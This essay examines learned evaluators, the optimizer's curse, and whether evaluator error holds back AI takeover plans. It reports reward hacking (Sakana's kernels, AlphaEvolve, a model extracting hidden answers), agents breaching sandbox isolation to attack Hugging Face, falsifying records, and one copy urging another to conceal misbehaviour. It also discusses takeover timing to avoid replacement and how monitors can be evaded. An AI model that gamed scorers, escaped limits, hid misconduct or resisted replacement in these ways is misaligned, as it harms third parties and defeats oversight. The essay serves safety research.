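In *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022), Millidge argues that an agent with a complex goal in the real world cannot compute exactly how good a state is. Such an agent therefore needs, in practice, a learned utility function, fitted to examples of states and their values that people or the environment provide. If that is right, the diamond maker needs a fallible evaluator just as the grade seeker does, and the only question is how the diamond maker uses it.

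One reply to Turner used the same distinction to argue that direct optimisation is sometimes unavoidable. An agent can act from habit when it has good behaviour to copy or many chances to practise. When it has neither, it must plan with its model of the world and score the results with a learned evaluator, since no true reward is available. A one-off product launch is close to this case.

A reasoning model, meaning a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers, falls between the two. It produces each sentence from habit. But if it drafts a plan, criticises it, writes a second draft and keeps the better one, it is carrying out a small direct search in which it both proposes and scores the plans. More thinking time can mean more drafts, and therefore more search pressure, even when no outside program ranks them.

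Using one model for both roles also makes the errors harder to catch. Suppose half of a model's draft plans contain a serious fault, and when the model reviews them, it misses 20% of the faulty plans and passes every sound one. About 17% of the plans that pass will then be faulty. Now suppose half of the faults come from something the model doesn't know, such as the rule that lights sold in Germany need a safety certificate. It can't catch any of those, so if it still misses 20% of the others, the faulty share of the plans that pass rises to 38%.

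Turner's agent decides how to search by predicting where its evaluator will fail. A reasoning model's search decisions, such as when to start again, when to distrust a plan that looks too good and when to stop, come largely from training. If that training used mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, it will have rewarded habits that catch mistakes in mathematics and programs, but those habits may not catch an overrated plan for a marketing campaign.

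### Do current models discount overrated plans?

There is little direct evidence from 2025 or 2026. The nearest results come from experiments with other purposes, and they point in different directions.

The cooking study by Lu and colleagues showed that strong models can find some of their own errors, but it tested only whether a model finds faults in a single plan. It doesn't show whether a model becomes more suspicious of a plan because that plan ranked first among many.

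The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied gave too much weight to the most lenient AI reviewer, which is closer to the opposite of what Turner predicts. Relying on the most lenient of several judges selects for a judge's error, just as best-of-N selects for an error in the score. But the same agents also gave up on their own hypotheses too quickly, so they weren't simply overconfident.

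Zhang, Zhou and colleagues penalise an agent for misjudging its plan's chance of success. Their method is the most direct attempt so far to give a language model the self-knowledge that Turner's agent needs, but they tested it only on tasks with known correct answers.

A better test would vary the number of candidates. An agent could draw 1, 100 or 10,000 plans, choose one with the help of a flawed critic, and then forecast that plan's true value. If errors are normally distributed, an agent that takes the critic's scores at face value will be right on average with one plan and increasingly overoptimistic as the number of plans grows. An agent that properly allows for the errors will be right on average in all three cases. Researchers could also let the agent decide how many plans to draw and see whether it stops earlier when the critic is worse. A language model may explain the optimizer's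 curse correctly when asked and still fail the test by repeating the top score as its forecast. Programming tasks would suit such a test, because hidden test suites can supply the true values.

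## Does evaluator error hold back dangerous plans?

If agents keep choosing plans that their evaluators overrate, there may be one benefit. An agent that set out to do something very harmful would choose its plan in the same way, so the plan would probably fail. The argument that evaluator errors act as a brake on dangerous agents has five premises:

1. Plans for very large harm, such as seizing power over a country or the whole world, are long and unlike anything anyone has done before.
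2. Very few of the candidate plans would work.
3. The agent can't rehearse such a plan, because people would notice the rehearsal and respond.
4. The agent's evaluator is therefore less reliable on these plans than on ordinary ones.
5. The harder the agent searches, the more it favours plans that look decisive but would fail.

If all five hold, an agent could be excellent at everyday work and still fail when it tries to take over.

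### Who argues for the brake?

Several people defended parts of this argument in blog posts, mostly in 2022 and 2023. They argued from examples, not experiments, and wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can.

*The bullseye framework*, a post by a computational physicist, comes closest to making the whole argument. The physicist thinks that every plan for world domination contains steps whose results nobody can calculate in advance. For example, solving the Schrödinger equation exactly for even a few atoms would take more units of memory than there are atoms in the universe. Physicists use approximations instead, and only experiments show whether these are good enough. Missing information also makes results hard to predict. Even a very intelligent agent probably couldn't guess someone's password on the first try from a log of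 their chats. An agent planning a takeover would therefore need trial and error, which takes time and may give the plan away.

The physicist adds that training removes an AI's flaws only in the tasks it trains on. Similarly, Bobby Fischer's belief in conspiracy theories never hurt his chess, so playing chess gave him no reason to drop it.

*Contra EY* defends the first premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had described an AI that gets unwitting people to build its first microscopic machines and then kills everyone at once. The post argues in response that new technology takes decades, however clever the inventor. Moderna made the first batch of its Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but that was 36 years after researchers first synthesised mRNA. The post predicts that an AGI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human labour.

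These durations are weak evidence about how long an AI would take because, as one commenter pointed out, they include long periods when few people were working on the problem.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman doubt that an AI could win by "3-dimensional chess", partly because the future is very hard to predict. A commenter replied that some dangers don't depend on superior long-range planning. For example, an AI with a long-term goal might behave well during training so that training doesn't change the goal. That plan is short and simple, although the AI would still have to pursue its goal later.

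None of these writers defends the fifth premise. *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world* (2023) contains a selection argument, but it concerns selection among AIs rather than plans. It predicts that before any AI can take over the world, one will wrongly believe that it can. Suppose ten AIs have the same ability, and each misjudges its own chances with a normally distributed error. The most optimistic of the ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations too optimistic on average, and is the most likely to act first. The post gives such a scenario a chance of over 10%, assuming fairly steady progress and several advanced AIs existing at once.

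The fifth premise therefore has to rest on theory and experiments about search in general, which support it only when the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed or depend on the plan. Errors that depend on the plan are plausible for a takeover, because such a plan would be unlike anything in the evaluator's training data, but nobody has measured them.

### Succeeding at the first try

Yudkowsky and others argue that people must make a dangerously capable AI safe on the "first critical try", because nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. The brake argument applies the same reasoning to the AI, which can't learn from a failed takeover if people shut it down afterward.

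In the comments on *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, the same physicist argues that an AI has no training data for running a secret worldwide conspiracy, so it has to guess at some steps. The physicist also thinks that winning is far harder than escaping and attacking. If so, many AIs could start a takeover but not finish one.

One critic replied that this gap might close quickly, because Go programs went from beating good players to beating the best in a few months. The physicist answered that a Go program can practise against itself at machine speed, whereas self-driving cars must handle rare events on real roads and have taken much longer than expected. I think a takeover is more like driving in this respect, but we can't tell from the comparison how long the gap would last.

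Another critic argued that a capable AI would know its own weaknesses. For example, an AI that can't do a backflip would avoid plans that need one, or get somebody to train it first. This is close to Turner's claim that agents will avoid searches in which they expect to fool themselves. The physicist replied that a takeover has some "backflip steps" that no plan can avoid. But an AI that understands this can still wait until it has improved. Its weaknesses would then delay a takeover by making it cautious, and no failed attempt would warn people that it was dangerous.

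Waiting is also risky for an AI, because its developers may replace it first. *Can the AI afford to wait* points out that a company may drop a model for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the board firing the chief executive. Suppose an AI has a 17% chance of success now and would have a 60% chance in a year. If the chance that its developers replace it before then is 50%, waiting gives it a 30% chance of success, so it should wait. If the chance of replacement is 80%, waiting gives it only a 12% chance, so it should act now. An AI that mistakenly puts its present chance at 50% will act now in both cases and will usually fail.

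The same post suggests that the least capable AI that could take over might still be worse than people at many mental tasks. If so, evaluator error would have to stop an agent that needs only a few exceptional skills rather than a nearly perfect plan.

What an AI needs in order to take over also depends on its opponents. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* distinguishes an AI that could take over alone from a group of AIs that could do so if they coordinated. It recommends making the rest of the world strong enough that no AI could take over alone. Better defences reduce the share of plans that would work, which strengthens the second premise. They may also make the AI's evaluator less accurate if the AI doesn't know about the defences.

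### What can the agent practise?

The third premise is true of a whole takeover but not of most of its parts. A commenter on *The bullseye framework* noted that developers will want AIs to be good at strategic planning, persuasion, cybersecurity and running large organisations. An AI could practise all of these in ordinary jobs without arousing suspicion.

Breaking into software is the clearest case where evaluator error does little to hold back dangerous plans. An agent that can get a copy of the target program can try thousands of attacks on its own machine, where the defenders can't see them. Each attempt quickly succeeds or fails, so the agent has a nearly exact checker. The live system may differ from the copy, and someone may be monitoring it, but the agent can discard nearly all its bad plans before it uses one.

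Physical technology gives slower feedback. *Contra EY* quotes an engineer who says that no existing factory runs entirely without people, and that a new batch of computer chips takes about 14 to 24 weeks to make even with the right machinery in place. An AI that needs a new kind of factory has to wait for people to build it, and they may ask what it is for.

The same engineer argues that simulating the physical world instead would require a simulation that is both accurate and fast enough to be useful, and doubts that one is possible for the hardest problems. A commenter replied that the AI doesn't need to predict every design. If it can't predict how some proteins behave, it can build its device from others that it predicts well, even if the result is larger and clumsier. Avoiding designs it can't predict is a form of the pessimism that some researchers recommend for learned critics. This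 can help a dangerous agent too, but only if at least one of the predictable designs is good enough.

Simulators also improve. *Contra EY* objected that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, couldn't handle groups of proteins or the small molecules that bind to them. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, handles both, though not always correctly, and predicting a shape is still much easier than designing a working machine.

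The agent still can't rehearse how people will respond to the plan as a whole. Suppose it practises 17 of a plan's 20 steps until they almost never fail, but the other three depend on how governments and rivals react, and each independently works half the time. The plan succeeds about 12.5% of the time, and more practice on the 17 steps can't raise that noticeably.

### Do evaluators keep up with planners?

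The fourth premise assumes that an agent's skill at judging plans falls behind its skill at making them. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, debated a similar question in December 2022. Their debate was about how people could supervise an AI, not how an AI judges its own plans.

In Christiano's simplified proposal, a planning model suggests plans, and a supervisor model answers people's questions about what the plans would do. People use those answers to decide how much to reward the planning model. Alfour imagined a supervisor that judges plans accurately up to a day ahead. In this scenario, the planning model becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes something whose harm appears only later. The supervisor doesn't detect the harm, and people approve the plan.

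Christiano asked how the planner had learned to plan years ahead without carrying out any plans that long. It might have learned to reason better, or to repeat a short-range method more times. He argued that whatever the planner learned, the supervisor should be able to learn too. In his proposal, the two models share most of one network and learn from the same data, so if the planner uses a calculator, the supervisor also gets the result.

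Alfour replied that the planner learns by acting. It might look up teaching methods on the internet, try them, and find that the first nine fail and the tenth works. Christiano answered that the supervisor would learn from those trials too. Alfour was more worried that the planner would come to rely on notes, tools and other systems, so that more of the thinking happened where the supervisor couldn't follow it. Christiano agreed that this could happen in principle, but thought it only moved the problem of supervising an AI to a larger system. They ran out of time before settling it.

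We shouldn't count on the same evaluator both to help people supervise a planner and to hold back dangerous plans through its errors. If Christiano is right, people can supervise capable planners, but evaluator error will limit dangerous agents less, because their own evaluators improve along with their plans. If Alfour is right, evaluator error may limit dangerous agents for longer, but people who rely on a similar evaluator will also find it harder to see what a plan would do.

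However, the supervisor has an easier job than the dangerous agent, because it has to recognise that a plan is an attempt to take power, whereas the agent has to know whether the attempt would succeed. A bank guard can stop a robbery without knowing whether it would have worked. Christiano made a related point when he said that he was worried about whether an AI would deliberately try to disempower people, not about whether it could accurately judge world-ending plans.

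Access to the same data may not be enough if the data include no tests of the newest plans. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the evaluator continued to do better than guessing only when its records kept being updated with results from real tests. An agent planning a takeover can run real tests on many parts of its plan, but not on the whole plan.

A better planner can also weaken this limit, even if the evaluator doesn't improve. In the earlier example of 87-step plans whose steps each work 90% of the time, only about 0.2% of the plans accepted by an evaluator with a 5% false-positive rate work. If the planner improves so that each step works 99% of the time, 42% of its proposed plans work, and so do 93% of those the evaluator accepts. But if the agent then tries plans ten times as long, the share of accepted plans that work falls to about 0.3%. In this example, evaluator error still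 limits the more capable agent, but at longer plans than before.

### How many attempts does the agent get?

Even a poor evaluator may not hold an agent back for long if the agent can keep trying. Take the evaluator from the earlier example, where about 17% of the accepted plans work. If the agent carries out ten of them, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

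1 − 0.83^10 = 84%

An agent that fails five times out of six is therefore still likely to succeed eventually if its failures cost it nothing. Now suppose that each failure has a 50% chance of alerting people, who then stop the agent for good. Let q be the share of accepted plans that work and d the chance that a failure ends the effort. On each attempt, the agent succeeds with probability q and is stopped with probability (1 − q) × d. Otherwise it tries again. With no limit on the number of attempts,

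chance of success = q / (q + (1 − q) × d) = 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.83 × 0.5) = 29%

The brake therefore depends at least as much on whether people notice failures as on how often the evaluator is wrong.

| Chance that a failure ends the effort | Eventual success if 17% of accepted plans work | Eventual success if 0.2% work |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 29% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 67% | 2% |
| 1% | 95% | 17% |

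These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is unlikely when one agent makes all of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all the agent's plans fail because they rest on the same false belief, and that otherwise each plan has a 34% chance of working. The average success rate is still 17%, but the chance of at least one success in ten attempts falls from 84% to 49%. But an agent that learns from its failures will do better on later attempts than the formula predicts.

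The physicist also expects the chance of being stopped to rise with each attempt, because early failures would bring closer monitoring, stricter rules and more safety research. One critic objected that when an AI fails to destroy the world, people build a more capable one. The physicist replied that the new AI would face stronger defences, perhaps including a thousand equally powerful safe AIs. Whether evaluator error keeps holding back dangerous plans then depends on whether those defences improve faster than the AIs that attack them, and on whether people take the earlier failures seriously.

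An agent could also make all its attempts at once. A commenter on *Contra EY* expects an AI to combine many kinds of attack, none certain to work alone. If ten independent attacks each have a 17% chance, the AI has the same 84% chance of at least one success, even if people notice every failure afterwards. The post's author replied that an AI which still depends on people for power and hardware couldn't risk this, because they might destroy the machines it runs on in response. Ten large attacks also need ten times the resources, and preparing them gives people more chances to notice.

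### Which dangerous tasks does the brake cover?

How much evaluator error holds back dangerous plans depends mainly on how quickly the agent learns that a plan has failed and how far the failure sets the agent back. The ratings below are judgements based on the arguments above, since nobody has directly measured the effect on harmful plans.

| Task | What the agent can test | What a failure costs it | Limit from evaluator error |
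|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into software it can copy | Nearly everything, in private | Almost nothing | Absent or very weak |
| Fraud against many separate victims | Each message or offer | Little, unless victims compare notes | Weak |
| Repeating an attack that people have already carried out | Little, but past cases are a guide | Often a lot | Moderate |
| Developing a new physical weapon | Parts of it, slowly | Months of work and a risk of discovery | Strong, but weaker as simulators improve |
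| Seizing power from people who can fight back | Separate skills, but not the whole plan | Probably the end of the effort | Strongest |

An AI may therefore become dangerous at some of these tasks well before others. One commenter on *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* sees no strong reason why an AI should overtake people in engineering and practical wisdom at the same time. Another notes that an AI can also learn strategy from the recorded successes and failures of others, though it will miss some of what people learn from experience.

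An agent may also be able to replace a plan from the bottom of the table with a series of easier ones. A commenter on *The first AGI will be a buggy mess* described an AI that slowly gains money and influence by making itself useful in important parts of the economy. The physicist considers something like this the most plausible route to a takeover, but thinks early AGIs would still fail at it. Most of the steps look like ordinary business, so the AI can try them, see the results and recover from mistakes. Evaluator error would hardly slow it down until it had to act openly against people, and by then it would have far more resources to make up for a bad plan.

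## Can plans chosen through evaluator error still do harm?

A plan that fails at its goal can still do harm, because every step the agent carries out changes the world. The brake argument overlooks this when it treats a dangerous plan as harmless once it fails. If the launch agent picks a pre-order campaign that its critic overrates, the company misses its sales target, and thousands of customers have also paid for lights that will arrive late. The critic scores only the success of the launch, so harm to customers doesn't affect the score unless somebody included it in the description of a good launch.

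### Which error will the search find?

The harm is also hard to foresee, because it depends on which of the evaluator's errors the search finds. Suppose an evaluator has 50 flaws, each of which affects one plan in 100,000 and adds a different large bonus to that plan's score. As in the earlier example with one flaw, a test on 100 plans would probably miss them all. An agent that searches 10,000 plans would nearly always find at least one flaw, and it would choose the plan with the largest bonus it found.

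Even a developer who knew all 50 flaws couldn't reliably predict which one the agent would exploit. The best guess is the flaw with the largest bonus, but a search of 10,000 plans finds that one only about 10% of the time. Two separate searches on the same task would exploit the same flaw about 5% of the time. The developer can predict that the winning score will be too high, but not what the agent will do, since one flaw might reward a misplaced decimal point in the budget and another might reward deleting customers' complaints.

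A much larger search is more predictable in one respect, because an agent searching a million plans would nearly always find and exploit the flaw with the largest bonus. But the developer could foresee this only if they already knew about that flaw, in which case they would probably have fixed it.

### The vault and its camera

A search can favour a harmful plan even when its simulator makes no mistakes. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that runs a building designed to protect a diamond. The AI controls many devices in ways too complicated for the owner to follow, so the owner can judge a plan only by what a camera shows afterwards. A learned simulator predicts what the camera will show next, given the camera's images and a proposed sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, a critic learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI carries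 out the actions whose predicted video the critic rates highest.

Some sequences of actions stop a thief, while others replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The critic can't tell the resulting videos apart, and tampering may even score higher. Suppose the best honest defence stops 95% of thieves, while a tampered camera shows the diamond 99.9% of the time, whether or not it is still there. An AI that finds both options will tamper with the camera. If one sequence in 1,000 tampers with the camera, an AI that picks a sequence at random will tamper 0.1% of the time, but one that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 random sequences will tamper 63% of the time.

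Improving the predictor doesn't help, because an accurate predictor correctly predicts the false video. The error is in the critic, which scores the video rather than the room. Turner's grade-seeking agent would knowingly tamper with the camera, whereas this search picks tampering only because the video scores well.

Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors would be sensible, but they don't want to rely on this. A capable enough system might fool all the sensors at once, and an owner who has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system is already in a dangerous position. They would rather use the information already in the predictor. To predict that a tampered camera will show a diamond, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, so they propose training a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond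 is still in the room.

People can supply correct training answers only for situations they understand. In those situations, a reporter that tells the truth gives the same answers as one that says what a person watching the video would believe. The training data therefore don't favour the truthful reporter, and any mistakes in people's answers favour the one that says what a person would believe. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests instead finding the normal reason why the diamond appears on camera, then checking whether the same reason explains each new prediction.

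The vault is a thought experiment, and nobody has observed a planner exploit its own critic in this way. But real systems have exploited scorers in similar ways, and the consequences have depended largely on what those systems had access to.

### Searches that fooled their scoring code

In February 2025, the start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which rewrites parts of AI software as kernels, small programs that run directly on Nvidia's chips. A language model wrote candidate kernels, and an evolutionary search kept those that scored well. Sakana claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the original code. Outsiders soon found many of these gains weren't real. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's later statement that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code and, in a number of cases, used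 it to avoid the check for correctness.

*Sakana walks back claims* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had claimed a speed-up. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice and got very different results, which should have made the company suspicious. The error damaged Sakana's reputation and wasted some time, but had little other effect.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a similar method for mathematics. A language model writes programs that look for mathematical objects, such as efficient ways to pack shapes together. A scoring program rates each object, and the language model then modifies the most successful programs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 problems and observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited scoring programs that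 only approximated the real requirement. For example, if a problem requires a function that is never negative but the scoring program checks it at only 1,000 points, a search can find a function that drops below zero between those points.

In one geometry problem, AlphaEvolve had to arrange points so that each had four others at exactly the same distance. The scoring program accepted distances that differed by a tiny amount, so AlphaEvolve put many points in almost the same place. The researchers dealt with such loopholes by using exact arithmetic or giving credit only for what they could prove. When they looked for the largest sofa that fits around a corner, they counted only the parts that provably stay inside the corridor throughout the move. AlphaEvolve then found the best-known shape. Across the study's 67 problems, it matched the best-known results in most cases and improved on several.

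Selection alone could explain both Sakana's and AlphaEvolve's results. A candidate that happens to avoid a check gets a high score, and the language model starts the next round from it. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examines thousands of runs in which agents built on three frontier models repeatedly revise code. It calls reward hacking a central failure of such systems. In reward hacking, the agent improves a proxy measure but not the real objective, which sometimes gets worse. To distinguish reward hacking from real improvement, the researchers test the code on tasks hidden from the agent.

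### When cheating spoils a safety test

Scores gained by exploiting an evaluator's errors cause a more serious problem when people use them to judge how dangerous a model is. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). A time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

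GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
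| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Excluding the cheating attempts makes the estimate extremely uncertain, because it removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as failures may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating.

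METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of competing models. The cheating harmed nobody directly, but it made the test much less useful for deciding which safeguards the model needed.

### The Hugging Face incident

The loopholes AlphaEvolve found affected only the scores of mathematical objects, but agents with more powerful tools can affect much more. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that agent evaluations are particularly hard to protect against gaming because agents can often run code or use the internet.

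In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each task asks an agent to exploit a particular weakness in a program and return a secret code as proof. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and some of these may be impossible. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet.

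Both forms of isolation failed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report describes how the agents gained access to Hugging Face's production systems, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

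Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right secret code for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the code, so they spent days looking for ways to fool such a check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI gives more weight to the agents' search for solutions online, though it also describes their efforts to satisfy the scorer.

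The check didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the scorer. Most of the agents already had a correct code, so OpenAI says their further efforts didn't improve their scores. The attack still harmed a company that had no part in the test. The agents' planning error prolonged this harm instead of limiting it, because many of them would have had no reason to continue the attack if they had understood the scorer correctly.

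The agents' motives are less certain than their actions. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on the company for their data. They also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse much of the material. They found mistakes in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI found that difficult tasks and long working times both made this behaviour more likely. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to use the board. This resembles the effect of search pressure, but agents that work longer also have more time to find the board, even if they don't compare more plans.

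Some of the agents that found the board recognised that the attack was unethical and refused to take part. Others also recognised this but joined anyway, one of them after another agent on the board told it to go ahead.

### From outside scorers to an agent's own critic

All of these systems exploited a scorer that people had supplied. None was a planner misled by its own critic, so the cases don't directly show how much harm that would cause. Training could connect the two problems, because reinforcement learning is itself a search. It tries many behaviours and strengthens those that score highly, including any that do so only because the grader has a flaw.

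OpenAI found examples of this while investigating the incident. During training, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a weakness in the test setup to copy the original and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Cheating and attempts to get around restrictions became more common over the training runs that contributed to the models in the incident. Training can therefore turn a grader's errors into habits that affect which plans an agent proposes, before it compares any. The same could happen to an agent trained against its own critic. OpenAI's data can't establish how much of the later attack resulted from habits learned in training.

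The agents' false belief about the ExploitGym scorer is a closer parallel to a faulty critic, because they wrongly judged whether an imagined scorer would accept their plans. But they got the belief from a published description of the benchmark, and there is no evidence that they arrived at it by comparing many plans and keeping the highest-scoring one. It is therefore an example of evaluator error, but not of selection for that error.

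The robot study by Khattar and colleagues gives more direct evidence about selection. A larger search picked more actions that the simulator had wrongly predicted to be safe. In the main experiment, it still slightly reduced safety violations overall, probably because it also found better plans.

Researchers could check whether evaluator error makes language-model agents' plans more harmful by extending the earlier test in which an agent draws 1, 100 or 10,000 plans. They would use a model that had never trained on its critic's scores, carry out the chosen plans in a sealed test environment, and record any damage to things the task didn't mention. If damage increased with the number of plans drawn, selection would be the likely cause, because the same model would have proposed all the plans.

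The researchers would also need to repeat the test with an evaluator that measures success exactly, because plans that succeed can do damage too. For example, an agent might free up disk space by deleting somebody's files. Only the extra damage under the learned critic would be due to the critic's errors. Finally, comparing these results with those of a model trained on the critic's scores would show whether training made the problem worse.

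### Would people notice and correct the problem?

People can arguably manage failures of this kind. Outsiders exposed Sakana's false speed-ups within days, and the mathematicians repaired AlphaEvolve's scoring programs and then got useful results. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed.

Models also often reveal in their written reasoning what they are doing. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites research by Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggests OpenAI would also detect more serious tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR credits OpenAI's monitoring and its decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. In the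 Hugging Face incident, some agents falsified parts of their own records, but the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small and easy to spot. When the agents reasoned about these falsifications, they focused on the automatic scorer, not human reviewers.

The usual safeguards might also have prevented much of the harm. OpenAI reports that agents' tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software it uses for customers. Based on tests after the event, it also says that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI was not running such monitors on these evaluations.

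OpenAI also failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents caused an outage in early July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations after making repairs. OpenAI's monitoring detected the later activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

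OpenAI has since introduced stricter rules that require staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It is also expanding training that rewards agents for recognising an impossible task and stopping. These changes may prevent similar attacks, but some kinds of harm can't be undone. Even after replacing stolen passwords, a company can't make sure that nobody keeps a copy of its private data.

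Correction can also make later failures harder to see. Suppose a model has 100 ways of cheating, and a monitor detects 95 of them. If training removes exactly those 95, the monitor will detect no more cheating, even though five ways remain. A developer who chooses the model with the fewest detected incidents is also selecting for the monitor's errors, just as best-of-N selects for a critic's errors.

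METR may become more concerned if future models show far less cheating, because they may have learned to avoid detection. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR already included attempts by one copy of GPT-5.6 Sol to make another conceal evidence of misbehaviour. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last. METR says that a conventional test before release can't establish whether a model has become more honest or only better at hiding misbehaviour, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.
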